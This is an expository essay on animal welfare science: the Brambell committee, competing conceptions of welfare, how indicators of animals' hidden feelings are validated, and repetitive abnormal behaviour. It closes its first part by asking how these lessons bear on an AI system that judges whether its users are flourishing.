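# What animal welfare science teaches about judging flourishing in beings under one's care

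## What it means for an animal or a person to do well

Animal welfare science studies how animals fare in the conditions people keep them in. It grew out of veterinary medicine and ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour, and its researchers work on farms, in zoos and in laboratories. Welfare here means how well an animal's life is going for the animal, not how useful or profitable the animal is to its owner. The word has much the same meaning when applied to people, and *Animal Welfare and Animal Welfarism*, a paper on veterinary ethics, treats it as roughly a synonym for wellbeing.

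Most researchers in the field think that an animal's welfare depends on how it feels, but nobody can observe another creature's feelings. A scientist can record what a sow eats, how fast she grows and how often she bites the bars of her pen, but has to infer from these records whether she is miserable. That inference can be wrong in either direction. Flourishing is even harder to judge, because it means doing well over time and in many respects, not just avoiding suffering. Animal scientists have only recently started using the word.

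### How farm conditions became a scientific question

After the Second World War, British farmers moved more of their animals indoors. Ruth Harrison, a Quaker from London with no standing in agriculture or science, began writing a book about these farms in 1961, supposedly because a campaign group had put a leaflet through her door. Kirchhelle (2021) tells the story in *Bearing Witness*, a biography of Harrison. Harrison's book, *Animal Machines*, came out in March 1964 with a foreword by Rachel Carson, the American biologist whose *Silent Spring* had made pesticides a public issue. Harrison described hens in dim, crowded cages and calves tethered in the dark on slatted floors. She called for an end to battery cages, permanent tethering and the methods then used in intensive veal production.

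Harrison also disputed the claim by defenders of the new farms that a calf can't be doing badly if it is putting on weight. She argued that antibiotics could keep animals on their feet in conditions that were bad for them, so growth no longer showed that an animal was doing well, even if it might once have.

The book was an instant bestseller, and within weeks the Ministry of Agriculture decided to set up a committee. The minister named F. W. Rogers Brambell, a zoologist at Bangor, as chairman in June 1964, according to Hansard (1964), the record of the British Parliament. The committee published its report on 1 December 1965. Its best-known recommendation, which the animal charity Brooke quotes in *Fifty years of the Five Freedoms* (2015), was that an animal should be free to stand up, lie down, turn around, groom itself and stretch its limbs. Such a modest list suggests how tightly farmers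 were confining animals at the time.

The legal results were limited. On the day of publication, a minister warned that most of the recommendations would need legislation (Hansard, 1965), and the government accepted a standing advisory committee in its reply (Hansard, 1966). Kirchhelle recounts that the ministry and the industry then pressed successfully for a few statutory standards and loose voluntary codes. The effect on science was larger, because the committee had insisted that judging these farms required knowing far more about how animals behave. Its judgement on the flooring of hens' cages soon prompted an experiment that let hens choose their flooring.

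Brambell explained the thinking two years later in *Professor Brambell's Address to the Society for Veterinary Ethology* (1967). He rejected the claim that continued productivity proves an animal is not suffering. Active people forced to sit still often put on weight, he pointed out, but they would not take this as a sign of contentment. He also objected to demands for scientific proof of suffering before anyone interfered with a farm. We judge another person's suffering by analogy with our own, from what the person tells us and from their looks, behaviour and health. We judge an animal's suffering in the same way, from its cries, expressions, reactions, behaviour, health and productivity. Brambell thought the difference was one of degree. That may understate the importance of speech, since a person, unlike a calf, can tell observers that they are wrong. But he was right that these assessments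 involve some subjective judgement. He asked ethologists to make that judgement more sensitive and more reliable, above all by finding signs of unease before it became acute.

### Three conceptions of animal welfare

Over the next thirty years, researchers did not agree on what they were measuring. *A Scientific Conception of Animal Welfare that Reflects Ethical Concerns* (Fraser, Weary and colleagues, 1997) opens with two dog owners out for a walk. One dog gets regular veterinary care and two low-fat meals a day, and walks on a leash. The other has burrs in its coat, gets plenty of food at irregular hours and has never worn a collar; cars killed its owner's previous two dogs. Each owner feels sorry for the other's dog, and they could both have their facts right.

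Fraser and colleagues trace disputes of this kind to three concerns, each of which some scientists have turned into a definition of welfare.

On the feelings conception, an animal does well if it is free of prolonged or intense fear, pain, hunger and other unpleasant states, and has ordinary pleasures. Ian Duncan, a leading defender of this view, observed that plants can also be healthy or sick, but it makes no sense to speak of a plant's welfare because plants don't feel. He conceded that a strict feelings view might imply that smoking harms a habitual smoker's health but improves their welfare, since they get pleasure and relief from cigarettes and may suffer little from the lung damage for years.

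According to the functioning conception, an animal does well if it is healthy, it grows normally, and its bodily and behavioural systems work as they should. Farmers and veterinarians often think this way, and one advantage is that disease, injury and growth are comparatively easy to measure. John McGlone proposed the most restrictive version in 1993, arguing that welfare is poor only when an animal's physiology is so disturbed that survival or reproduction suffers. Pain and fear would then not matter in themselves, although concern about them is a large part of why people wanted the research.

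The natural-living conception is the hardest to define. Fraser and colleagues treat an animal's nature as a set of adaptations, many of which are conditional rules, such as to huddle when cold and pant when hot. On their account, a pig lives according to its nature if it can use these adaptations when it needs them, even if it is never cold. This is better than an early version, under which an animal should perform every behaviour in its repertoire. Piglets huddle when they are cold and give distress calls when someone takes them from their littermates, but giving them cause to do either doesn't improve their lives.

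How an animal feels, how well its body functions and how naturally it lives often agree as measures of welfare. A pig that is cold and cannot huddle feels bad, may fall ill and is not living as pigs naturally do. The measures conflict when an animal's adaptations no longer fit its surroundings. A calf that drinks from a bucket gets all the milk it needs and may still have a strong, frustrated urge to suck, so it can function well but feel bad. A pig that breathes polluted air may develop lung damage without seeming to notice.

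Fraser and colleagues conclude that none of the three is enough on its own, and that no experiment could show which matters most, because the disagreement is about values. They warn that scientists tend to avoid this disagreement by redefining welfare as something they already know how to measure, such as the level of a stress hormone or the incidence of disease, which makes the value judgement harder to see but does not remove it.

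### Two hens

Which of two laying hens is better off can depend on what we mean by doing well. One hen might live in a conventional cage, free of disease and laying well, while the other ranges outdoors, scratches in the soil, bathes in dust and carries intestinal worms.

Real farms show a less tidy version of this contrast. Most of the world's 7.5 billion laying hens live in conventional cages, according to *Laying hen mortality in different indoor housing systems* (2021), and the cages stop them from nesting, foraging, perching and dust-bathing, all of which hens have a strong drive to do. Free-range systems allow these behaviours but add risks. *Effects of outdoor ranging on external and internal health parameters for hens*, an Australian study, lists those that earlier research had found: disease, heat stress, predators, parasites, pecking injuries and death. *Implications for Welfare,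 Productivity and Sustainability* (2016) reports that in New Zealand flocks, 6.3% of free-range hens had died by 63 weeks of age, against 2.9% in furnished cages, which are larger cages with perches and nests. It also reports a survey of 1,486 British flocks in 2009, in which an average of 9.5% of free-range hens died by the end of lay, significantly more than in cages.

So the caged hen is doing better if welfare is good functioning, and the ranging hen is doing better, despite her worms, if it is natural living. If welfare is feeling, the description does not show which hen is better off. The caged hen may be badly frustrated or may have got used to the cage. The ranging hen may not notice a few worms or may feel ill from many, and she may spend part of the day afraid of hawks. To rank the two by how they feel, someone has to find out how much each of these things matters to a hen, and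 most methods in animal welfare science are attempts to do that.

Even judgements about how well an animal functions are less secure than they look. Sibanda, O'Shea and colleagues (2020) report in *Managing Free-Range Laying Hens* that hens which began using the range early had more signs of disease at the end of lay but were significantly more likely to have survived. Examining only the survivors would have made ranging look purely harmful. They call the study indicative, and it compared free-range hens only with one another, so it can't show whether they do better than caged hens. Nor are all parasites worse in free-range flocks. *The Relationship between Animal Welfare and Farm Profitability*, which compares Chinese farms, reports that free-range flocks had fewer red mites, better beaks and more room, while caged flocks had more space at feeders and drinkers. The total welfare scores were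 about equal, but that result depends as much on how the measures were weighted as on the condition of the hens.

### Is natural behaviour good in itself?

*Understanding the multiple conceptions of animal welfare* points out that some advocates of natural living at least sometimes treat a natural life as part of welfare in its own right, whatever it does for an animal's feelings. If they valued dust-bathing only because hens enjoy it, or because it keeps their feathers in order, their view would be the same as one of the other two views of welfare.

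In *The Natural Behavior Debate* (2020), the philosopher Heather Browning observes that critics have repeatedly shown that some natural behaviours lower welfare and some unnatural ones raise it, yet the appeal to nature survives. She thinks this is because the two sides disagree about what welfare is, rather than about which conditions affect it. One side holds that welfare consists in living as a member of one's kind does, and the other that it consists in the animal's own experience. Browning takes the second side, arguing in her thesis, *If I Could Talk to the Animals* (2019), that welfare is the subjective experience of an individual over its lifetime.

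In his address, Brambell distinguished two ways a cage can block a behaviour. It can remove the trigger, as when a hen's eggs are taken away and the urge to brood may never start. Or it can leave the urge but prevent the act, as when a cage is too low for a cockerel to stand up and crow. Brambell expected the hen to suffer much less stress than the cockerel. On Browning's view, a hen that never feels the urge to brood has lost nothing by not brooding, unless brooding would have given her some pleasure. On the natural-living view, she has lost part of a hen's life whether or not she misses it. Browning's view seems stronger for hens, since it is hard to say who is harmed by the loss. It is harder to accept when the keeper has bred or raised an animal so that it wants very little.

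### From less suffering to flourishing

For most of its history the field has concentrated on suffering, which was the more urgent problem. In 2025 twenty scientists and scholars, all at European institutions, set out what they thought it should focus on next in *A consensus on the definition of positive animal welfare*. Rault, Bateson and colleagues agreed on the definition through a survey, two days of discussion and a vote. They define positive animal welfare as "the animal flourishing through the experience of predominantly positive mental states" together with the development of competence and resilience.

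The word "predominantly" allows for bad days. Animals acquire competence by exploring, playing and making decisions, and it helps them meet challenges and use opportunities later. Resilience is the capacity to keep or regain healthy physical and mental functioning when something goes wrong. Rault and colleagues say explicitly that nobody should use animals' resilience to excuse painful practices. They also want animals to have choices and be able to pursue goals. They do not count relief from pain as positive welfare, because treating a lame cow, for example, is important but only removes something bad.

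How much straw and space a farmer provides depends on whether the aim is to prevent problems or to help animals do well. Twenty grams of straw a day for each pig reduces tail-biting, which causes injuries and is common on pig farms. But pigs spend more time rooting as the amount of straw increases, up to about 250 grams a day. A calf in an indoor pen needs about 3 square metres to rest properly and about 20 to play fully. A farmer who asks only how to prevent problems will stop at the lower figure in both cases.

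Rault and colleagues admit that scientists cannot yet apply their definition with a checklist. The definition also leaves open whether competence and resilience are part of flourishing in their own right, or matter because competent, resilient animals feel better in the long run. Someone who holds Browning's view would have to say the latter, and would then want evidence that such animals do feel better.

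### Accounts of human wellbeing

Philosophers have a similar disagreement about people and usually sort the answers into three groups. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that its pleasant experiences outweigh its unpleasant ones. Others hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, whether or not they feel any different as a result. Someone who never discovers that their partner has deceived them for years may have a pleasant life, but not the life they wanted. A third view is that certain things, such as friendship, knowledge and health, are good for a person even if the person neither wants nor enjoys them. This view can explain what is wrong when people with very few chances learn to want very little and are satisfied, but it raises the question of who decides which things are good for everyone.

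Williams (2021), in *From human wellbeing to animal welfare*, draws on psychology to distinguish hedonic wellbeing (pleasure), eudaimonic wellbeing (purpose and the use of one's capacities) and social wellbeing. Williams suggests that scientists might look for all three in animals.

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele has one of the most inclusive definitions of flourishing. In *Flourishing Considerations for AI* (2026), he and Jonathan Teubner describe it as a state in which every aspect of a person's life is good, including their surroundings. Flourishing comes in degrees, and nobody fully attains it. VanderWeele's questionnaire has two questions on each of six domains: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. The first five are ends in themselves, and financial security is a means to them. VanderWeele and Teubner don't claim that the six are exhaustive.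 The psychologist Carol Ryff's older scheme includes autonomy, which is missing from the six and matters a good deal when someone else is in charge.

### Being under someone's care

Here, a being is under care when someone else controls much of how it lives and also judges how it is doing. Brambell's committee considered an extreme case, in which modern farmers could determine an animal's space, food, air, light, bedding and company from birth to slaughter. For a creature so completely under control, the committee wrote, "this total human responsibility must be acknowledged". Control is a matter of degree, and a cat that comes and goes as it likes is much less fully under care than a caged hen.

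A keeper controls which options an animal has. A hen can show that she likes dust only if someone has given her some, so what a keeper learns from watching her depends on what the keeper has provided. The keeper also chooses what to measure, and keepers often have interests of their own. The farmers who told Brambell that egg yield was the only reliable objective measure of a hen's welfare were also selling the eggs. They may have been sincere, and some zoologists argued much the same on evolutionary grounds. But when a measure of welfare also measures the keeper's income, the keeper has little reason to find out where welfare and income diverge. Keepers also cannot wait until the science is finished to make judgments, a point Brambell made by asking his audience whether, if their child were suffering, they would want a measurement first.

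An AI system that talks with people every day can come to hold part of this position. The company that runs it decides what it offers and which signs of success to record, perhaps ratings or return visits, and earns money when people come back. VanderWeele and Teubner want developers to judge such products by whether their users flourish, which would require a person or a system to assess whether they do. Unlike hens, users can say how they are, give reasons, object to how they have been judged and, in most cases, leave. The question is which lessons from sixty years of judging animals apply to an AI system that tries to judge whether people are flourishing, and which fail because people can speak and decide for themselves.

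## How to test a sign of a feeling nobody else can observe

Brambell asked ethologists for more reliable signs of unease, but a sign's reliability is hard to check when nobody else can observe the unease. An ecologist who estimates biodiversity from a few species can, with enough time and money, count the others and see how good the estimate was. By contrast, Browning (2023), in *Validating Indicators of Subjective Animal Welfare*, calls an animal's experience a "hidden" target because scientists never get true values to compare their indicators with.

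Welfare scientists want to know an indicator's construct validity, which is how accurately it reflects the state it is supposed to measure. Psychologists face the same question when they ask whether a test score reflects intelligence. Georgia Mason, a welfare scientist at the University of Guelph in Canada, thinks her colleagues too easily forget to ask it. In *Assessing laboratory animal welfare* (2026), she warns that quick cage-side checks, automated sensors and composite scores are appealing because they produce numbers with little effort, whether or not the numbers have much to do with how the animal feels.

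### The steps from sign to feeling

Browning separates the likely causes of a feeling, such as isolation or lack of food, from its likely effects, such as a cry or a faster heartbeat. Nobody can observe the feeling in between, but a scientist can change a cause and see whether the effect follows. Her example is a 2015 experiment in which Elodie Briefer and colleagues gave goats food or company in some trials, and in others isolated them or let them see food they could not reach. Meanwhile, they recorded the goats' ear positions, calls and heart rates.

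Suppose that goats give a certain call more often in the bad conditions. To conclude that a goat in some barn feels bad because it gives this call, one needs five premises:

1. Goats feel worse when they are alone or can't reach food they can see.
2. They reliably give the call more often in those conditions.
3. They do so because of how they feel, and not because of something else that differs between the conditions, such as how active they are.
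4. The same link holds for the goat in the barn, which may differ in age, breed or health from the goats in the experiment.
5. Nothing else in the barn is making it call.

Only the second is a plain observation. The first is an assumption, and Browning asks scientists to have independent grounds for it, such as the fact that goats are social animals that signal distress to one another. The third causes the most trouble in practice.

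### Five tests

Mason describes five ways to test an indicator, each with its own assumption about how feelings connect to things we can observe.

People can say how they feel, so researchers can record what else happens in people who report a feeling and look for the same signs in animals. Heavy salivation, groaning and high blood levels of a signalling molecule called Substance P accompany nausea in people, which supports using them as signs of nausea in dogs. This assumes that dogs and people inherited the relevant biology from a common ancestor. The assumption is weaker for more distantly related species, and it can fail even among close relatives. Paul and Mendl (2025), in *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, note that frightened chimpanzees and bonobos bare their teeth but few other primates do.

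Scientists can also put animals in a situation they avoid when they have a choice. Zebrafish prefer deep water to shallow. In *Measures of Anxiety in Zebrafish (Danio rerio)*, Blaser and Rosemberg (2012) confined some fish to a shallow tank for fifteen minutes, and these fish kept closer to the walls than fish in a deep tank. Mason cites the experiment as support for treating wall-hugging as a sign of negative feeling, assuming that animals avoid what feels bad. Blaser and Rosemberg are more cautious, because handling, isolation and an unfamiliar tank probably frighten a fish in almost any such test, and it may avoid shallow water only once it is already afraid. They also found that wall colour changed how strongly fish preferred deep water, but depth did not affect their preference for black walls over white. They concluded that the two preferences, both of which researchers had used to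 measure anxiety, are not interchangeable.

A third method relies on evolution. If feelings evolved to help animals deal with threats, an animal should feel bad in circumstances that would have endangered its ancestors, even if they are harmless in a laboratory. A young mouse in the wild would be in danger without its mother, and laboratory mice that lose their mothers too early mouth the bars of their cages more. This is evidence that bar-mouthing indicates poor welfare, although the evidence on repetitive behaviour as a whole is mixed. The method requires knowing how the ancestors lived. Paul and Mendl point out that polar bears and male emperor penguins fast every year and may well not feel chronically hungry. They also note that a rat is more likely to fear a bright room than a dark one because it is nocturnal.

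Drugs offer a fourth test. The elevated plus maze is a raised, cross-shaped platform with some arms enclosed by walls and others open. Rats and mice tend to explore it but spend most of their time in the enclosed arms. If a drug that relieves anxiety in people makes them venture out more, that suggests anxiety was keeping them in. Heesbeen, van Kampen and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of SSRIs on unconditioned anxiety*, reviewed 105 articles that tested a common class of antidepressants in the maze, and found that the drugs seemed to reduce anxiety-like behaviour. But the results varied widely, the reporting was poor and publication bias was likely, so the true effect may be smaller. The test assumes that a drug changes an animal's feelings as it changes ours, but some drugs act quite differently in different species. A drug can also make an animal more or less active without changing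 how anxious it is.

The last test is whether a new indicator agrees with one that scientists have already validated. In *The Sheep Grimace Scale as an indicator of post-operative distress and pain*, Häger, Biernot and colleagues (2017) scored the eyes, ears, head position and lips of sheep before and after surgeons cut through a bone in one hind leg. These scores had a moderate correlation of 0.47 with a veterinarian's clinical score, which covered tooth-grinding, appetite, restlessness and lameness. Either score therefore accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other.

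Checking the grimace scale against the clinical score looks circular, because agreement proves little if the clinical score was never a good measure of pain. The check is no longer circular if the older indicator has passed one of the other tests, but the new one still inherits its errors, and Browning warns that errors grow as researchers use one indicator to validate the next. It is also a mistake to treat the older indicator as the truth. Some of the sheep had much higher grimace scores than expected from their clinical scores, and post-mortems later showed that their implants had failed. Their faces may have shown pain that the clinical score missed, in which case the disagreement counts in favour of the new scale.

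### Why passing several tests counts for more

Browning takes from the philosopher William Wimsatt the advice to avoid long chains of reasoning, because a chain fails if any step does. Ten steps that are each 90% reliable give the right answer only about 35% of the time. Separate lines of evidence for the same conclusion can instead make it more reliable. Suppose each of three tests would pass a worthless indicator one time in five. If their errors are independent, all three will pass it only once in 125 times, but if they rely on the same false assumption, all three may pass it almost as often as one does.

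The variety of the tests matters more than their number. Suppose a sign appears in people who say they feel ill and in animals confined somewhere they avoid, and fades when the animals get a suitable drug. A critic would then have to explain why the inferences from shared biology, avoidance and the drug's effect were all wrong in the same direction.

The five tests are not fully independent, though. The test that uses human reports and the one that uses drugs both depend on animals' brains working somewhat like ours. The conditions scientists choose can also share a flaw. An isolated goat and a goat that can't reach its food might both be agitated as well as unhappy, and a sign of agitation would then pass both tests as a sign of unhappiness. Scientists might expose the error by adding an exciting pleasure, but not by adding another condition that is both upsetting and exciting.

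### How a valid indicator can still mislead

An ideal indicator would be responsive, changing by degrees with even small changes in feeling, and selective, reflecting only the feeling in question. Mason says no perfect indicator exists, so scientists have to know how each one tends to fail. They may infer a change in feeling that did not happen, which is called a false lead, or miss one that did, which is called a false null.

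Weight loss is a valid sign of suffering in many sick laboratory animals, but a technician who only weighs them can miss serious illness. In an acute illness, an animal may be close to death before it has had time to lose much weight. A sick animal may also lose less weight because it moves less and so burns less energy. Its weight may even rise because of stress hormones or fluid in the abdomen. Animals can also lose weight without suffering, as penguins do during their yearly fast.

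Stress hormone levels rise when an animal meets a predator, but according to the Oxford zoologist Marian Stamp Dawkins, they also rise when it expects food or sex. In *Animal welfare with and without consciousness* (2017), Dawkins concludes that these hormones show arousal and readiness to act, not whether the animal's situation is good or bad. *A functional framework for a comprehensive study of welfare in fishes* makes the same point about heart rate, which may rise from excitement or fear.

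The sheep study measured both kinds of error. Observers looked at 66 pictures, half from before surgery and half from after, and judged whether each sheep was in pain. They were right 68.2% of the time. They saw pain in about 45% of the pictures from before surgery and missed it in about 18% of those from after. When deciding which sheep get painkillers, it may be better to see pain that isn't there than to miss pain that is. Sheep are also hard to judge because, as prey animals, they generally hide all but severe pain, according to the veterinary guidelines *Anaesthesia for pigs, sheep, goats and cattle involved in biomedical research*.

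How responsive an indicator needs to be depends on its use. To compare two painkillers, a scientist wants a measure that rises steadily with pain. European law requires laboratories to classify procedures as mild, moderate or severe. Mason suggests that a cruder measure that changed only at the boundaries between categories could be more useful for that purpose. Nobody has yet established a set of measures that reliably separates the categories.

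### Emotions, moods and cumulative experience

Some disputes about indicators disappear once it is clear how long a feeling lasts. Mason lists different possible indicators for different timescales:

| State | What it is | Possible indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | A short response to a particular event, such as fear or pain | Escape, cries, facial expression, heart rate |
| Mood | A longer state with no obvious immediate cause, lasting hours to weeks in people | Judgement bias, startle response, apathy, condition of the coat |
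| Cumulative experience | The sum of emotions and moods over a long period, up to a lifetime | Early ageing, shrinkage of the hippocampus (a brain region), shortened telomeres (the caps on chromosomes) |

Paul and Mendl suggest that each good or bad event causes a brief spike of emotion and leaves the animal's mood slightly higher or lower than before. Mood then affects how the animal judges the next uncertain situation, much as past experience affects what a person expects. Judgement bias tests rely on this effect. An animal might learn that one tone means food and another means an unpleasant burst of noise, and then hear a tone in between. If it reacts as though the noise were coming, researchers infer a low mood.

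Such a test could help compare two kinds of housing but would be a poor way to find out whether this morning's injection hurt. A cry might show whether it did, but shows little about the past month. Shortened telomeres might reflect years of hardship in an animal that is now living well, so they would mislead a keeper who took them as a sign of its present mood.

Indicators can also change too quickly or too slowly for a study to detect. In the sheep, the initial rise in the stress hormone cortisol was not statistically significant, and levels were back to normal within a week of surgery. Measuring cortisol in the second week would have shown nothing wrong, though the animals were still lame on day 17. *Non-invasive physiological indicators of welfare in dairy cows* compared housing conditions over six weeks, which may have been too short for any lasting change in welfare to appear in the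 cows' physiology. *Assessing Animal Welfare* (2026), a handbook that Mason edited with Birte Nielsen and Michael Mendl, groups indicators by timescale for this reason and describes the false leads and false nulls to expect from each.

Paul and Mendl also say mood may depend mostly on whether events turn out better or worse than the animal expected, as some experiments with people suggest. If so, counting the pleasant things in an animal's day would be a poor guide to its mood, because the animal may have come to expect them. Research on this in animals has barely begun.

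### If private experience can never be checked

Mason concedes that nobody has ever compared one of these inferences with what an animal actually felt. Philosophers call this the problem of other minds, and no amount of validation fully solves it.

A sceptic may doubt only that these inferences are certain. Inferences are uncertain in every science that studies things it can't observe directly, and several tests with different assumptions are unlikely to all give the same wrong answer. Doubt about whether an animal feels anything at all is harder to answer, because a creature with no feelings could still avoid harm, react to dangers its ancestors faced and respond to drugs, and so might pass most of the tests. Paul and Mendl accept this and define an affective state by what an animal will work to get or avoid. Their definition covers many invertebrates and leaves open whether they feel anything.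 The tests therefore support a conditional conclusion: if this animal has feelings, this is a sign that they are bad. Few people would dispute that dogs or cows have feelings, but scientists still disagree about insects.

Much of what scientists infer about how animals feel depends on what people have said about their own feelings. Researchers know what nausea looks like in people, and which drugs relieve anxiety, largely because people have told them how they feel.

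### Welfare without consciousness

Dawkins thinks the argument from human feelings to animal feelings has weakened as neuroscience has advanced. People can do the same thing with or without awareness. They can breathe or play well-practised music without thinking about it, and they react emotionally to angry or happy faces they don't know they have seen. So an animal that behaves as we do when we are afraid might feel fear, or it might be reacting without feeling any, as we sometimes do. Dawkins once held that feelings were the key to welfare and now considers that a mistake.

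Marian Stamp Dawkins proposes that welfare science ask whether an animal is healthy and has what it wants, without waiting to settle whether it is conscious. She does not deny that animals are conscious. She kept this definition of welfare in *The Science of Animal Welfare*. Both parts are observable, and each makes up for a weakness in the other. A caged migratory bird may be well fed and safe but spend hours fluttering against the bars when it is time to migrate, which a health check could miss. Health has to be checked too, because animals sometimes want things that harm them. Knowing what an animal wants also helps to interpret its stress hormones, because a rise means something different if the animal is trying to reach the thing that caused it.

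Dawkins's proposal to judge welfare by whether animals are healthy and have what they want is a good guide to what to measure, but it is less convincing as a definition of welfare. If an animal's wants involve no feeling, it is unclear why frustrating them would be bad for the animal, and Dawkins grants that for many people feelings are the reason to care about animals. Mason's view seems better. It holds that animals have more positive moods and emotions as a result of being healthy and having what they want. On that view, health and satisfied wants are causes of welfare, in Browning's sense, and scientists have to test how well they predict feelings, as with any other indicator.

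### How rigorous the research is

In *Animal welfare research is fascinating, ethical, and useful*, Mason (2023) argues that welfare studies need results that are less biased and more repeatable, results that apply better outside the laboratory, and measures that more reliably capture what researchers think they capture.

Part of Mason's case comes from biomedical experiments on animals, of which at best half are replicable. In one survey of 271 publications, only 12% reported assigning animals to groups at random. She also has evidence from her own field. Frank Tuyttens and colleagues had students score videos of cattle, and those who believed the animals were hot recorded more panting. Researchers in Mason's laboratory read the introductions of 71 papers on judgement bias and could not work out the aim of 8 of them. On relevance, she cites Dawkins's warning that what holds for 50 birds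 in a small pen may not hold for 50,000 in a poultry house.

Her most serious worry is that scientists decide what a measure means after they see the result, which is called HARKing ("hypothesising after the results are known"). *Evidence of HARKing in mouse behavioural tests of anxiety* (Rosso, Herrera and colleagues, 2024) examined 206 publications in which researchers gave mice diazepam (Valium) and recorded how much they explored an open arena or dipped their heads into holes in a board. Diazepam can relieve anxiety, which should increase exploration, or sedate the mice, which should reduce it. Which effect it has depends partly on the dose, but the doses in these studies were comparable.

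The mice explored more in roughly half of the results and less in the other half. Where they explored more and the researchers had stated a prediction, the researchers described diazepam as an anti-anxiety drug in 42 of 46 results. Where the mice explored less, the researchers described it as a sedative in 35 of 42. None of the 206 publications described diazepam's effect as unexpected. Rosso and colleagues estimate that, for the open arena, about 80% of the researchers who stated a prediction formed it after seeing the result. Allowing for a fair amount of publication bias lowers this to 72%. Even if we generously assume that nobody with a vague prediction did the same, the figure across all the studies would be between 21% and 34%.

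Most of these researchers were studying some other drug and had included diazepam only to check that their test worked. A check that counts as a success however the mice behave cannot detect a bad test. This is particularly a problem when drugs are used to validate indicators, because that method depends on predicting which way the drug should change the indicator. Mason recommends that scientists register their predictions before an experiment and stop treating an indicator as valid once it has failed.

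## Repetitive abnormal behaviour as a sign of poor welfare

Some zoo tigers walk along the edge of their enclosure so often that they wear a track in the ground. Sows in small stalls bite the bars, or chew with empty mouths until their saliva froths. Laboratory mice run in circles or turn backflips, mostly in the dark, when they are most active. Hens with no nest box pace before they lay, and hens with no litter to scratch in are more likely to peck at one another's feathers.

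Scientists call acts that animals repeat for no apparent purpose abnormal repetitive behaviour. The best-known kind is stereotypic behaviour, or stereotypies, which includes pacing and bar-biting. Mason and Latham (2004) estimated in *Can't stop, won't stop* that over 85 million farm, laboratory and zoo animals perform stereotypies.

An appendix to the Brambell committee's report described repetitive abnormal behaviour as a sign of "prolonged and intense emotional disturbances", and researchers now routinely use it to assess the welfare of pigs, poultry, laboratory animals and zoo animals. But some keepers regard it as a habit left over from earlier problems, or as evidence that an animal is coping. Dawkins argued in 2021 that some stereotypies are no more a sign of poor welfare than a dog repeatedly chasing a ball on a beach.

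### How the behaviour develops

Mason and Kitchenham (2025), in *Assessing the Validity of Abnormal Repetitive Behaviours*, a review that draws on hundreds of papers, describe two routes from a poor environment to a repeated act. One begins with a natural behaviour that the animal cannot carry out:

1. The animal is strongly motivated to do something, such as forage, suck or burrow, and its housing prevents it.
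2. In its frustration it tries to escape, goes through the motions without the usual object, starts the act and breaks off, or does something that seems irrelevant, such as grooming.
3. The frustration continues, so the animal does this again and again. If doing it brings some relief, that encourages more of it.
4. With repetition the movement becomes a routine and varies less.

Piglets weaned too early rub their snouts against other piglets' bellies, much as they would massage a sow's udder. The younger they are at weaning, the more of them do it and the longer they spend on it. Surroundings also help make repetitive behaviour look mechanical, since an animal in a small square cage has few ways to walk around.

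The other route to repetitive behaviour is through changes in the brain. Circuits linking the cortex with the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, help an animal choose an action, stop it and switch to another. Growing up in a barren cage or without company may impair the development of these circuits, and prolonged stress may change how they work. The animal then finds it harder to suppress a triggered action, or to switch to another once it has started.

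Two strains of laboratory mice show how much this control matters. When researchers restricted their food, DBA/2 mice began climbing repeatedly on the cage lid, while C57BL/6 mice lost just as much weight but hardly climbed this way. In C57BL/6 mice under this kind of stress, the front of the cortex restrains the activity of dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the basal ganglia. In DBA mice the restraint is weaker. But this is a difference between strains, and it is harder to show that housing causes the behaviour by changing the brain. Kitchenham, MacLellan and Paletta (2024) say in *Do housing-induced changes in brain activity cause stereotypic behaviours in laboratory mice?* that it is still uncertain how, or even whether, this happens. The brain explanation is therefore plausible but less well supported than the frustration explanation.

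Frustration and weak behavioural control can affect the same animal at once. *Frustration and perseveration in stereotypic captive animals* (Latham and Mason, 2010) describes them as complementary, since frustration gives the animal a reason to start a repetitive behaviour and weak control makes it hard to stop.

### Worse housing, better-off individuals

Mason and Latham reviewed published research to answer two questions, and their answers seem to conflict. They first looked at studies that compared situations, such as different kinds of housing, and found that approximately 68% of situations that "cause/increase stereotypies also decrease welfare". According to Mason and Kitchenham, the figure comes from 196 studies.

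Among animals kept in the same poor environment, those that performed more stereotypies appeared to be better off in 54 of 90 studies (60%) and worse off in 20 (about 22%). The other 16 studies found no apparent relationship.

Both percentages are shares of studies, not weighted by the size of each study or the strength of the effect it found. So we can't conclude that a particular cage has a 68% chance of being bad for the animal pacing in it, or that 60% of pacing animals are doing well.

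An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a farmer keeps ten mink in barren cages and ten in large, well-furnished ones, and we somehow know each animal's welfare on a scale from 0 (worst) to 10 (best).

| Invented numbers | Mink that pace | Mink that do not pace | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barren cages | 6 mink, each scoring 4 | 4 mink, each scoring 2 | 3.2 |
| Furnished cages | 1 mink, scoring 8 | 9 mink, each scoring 7 | 7.1 |

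Pacing is six times as common in the barren cages as in the other cages, and average welfare there is less than half as high, so pacing correctly indicates the worse housing. But within each kind of cage, the mink that pace are better off than those that don't, and the four worst-off animals on the farm are in barren cages and never pace.

Pooling all twenty mink would hide this. The seven that pace would average about 4.6 and the other thirteen about 5.5, so the pacing mink would look worse off, but only because most of them live in the worse cages. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

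The mistake matters in practice because a farmer could get rid of pacing by breeding from the animals that pace least. Mason and Kitchenham report that mink from lines that perform a lot of repetitive behaviour are more fertile, have larger litters and lose fewer young. When researchers bred deer mice for less backflipping, the mice reproduced badly and seemed inactive and overweight. Good reproduction does not prove that an animal feels well, but these results give no reason to think that breeding out the behaviour makes animals happier.

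### What the behaviour shows about mood

Mason and Kitchenham apply Mason's five validation tests to repetitive abnormal behaviour. They conclude that when housing or husbandry causes it, the behaviour reliably indicates that the animals are in a bad mood or have had bad experiences over a long period. More severe behaviour generally indicates a worse or longer-lasting problem.

Some of the evidence comes from people. In a study of former prisoners of war, most said that they had paced, exercised repetitively or performed rituals after four weeks in solitary confinement. In Romanian orphanages where neglect was extreme, 50% to 80% of the children rocked on their hands and knees or shifted from foot to foot at the rails of their cribs. Among schoolchildren, students and psychiatric patients, those who report the most anxiety or distress often perform the most repetitive behaviour.

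Animals often perform more repetitive abnormal behaviour when their conditions are worse. Giving farmed mink a ball and a chew chain did not reduce their pacing. Tunnels together with objects to chew roughly halved it, and climbing structures or large cages full of things that mink like reduced it by three-quarters or more. Hungry hens paced more the less food they got and the longer the restriction lasted. Anti-anxiety drugs reduced the hens' pacing, and prevented it if given before it began. The barren cages that cause the behaviour in mice also shorten their lives.

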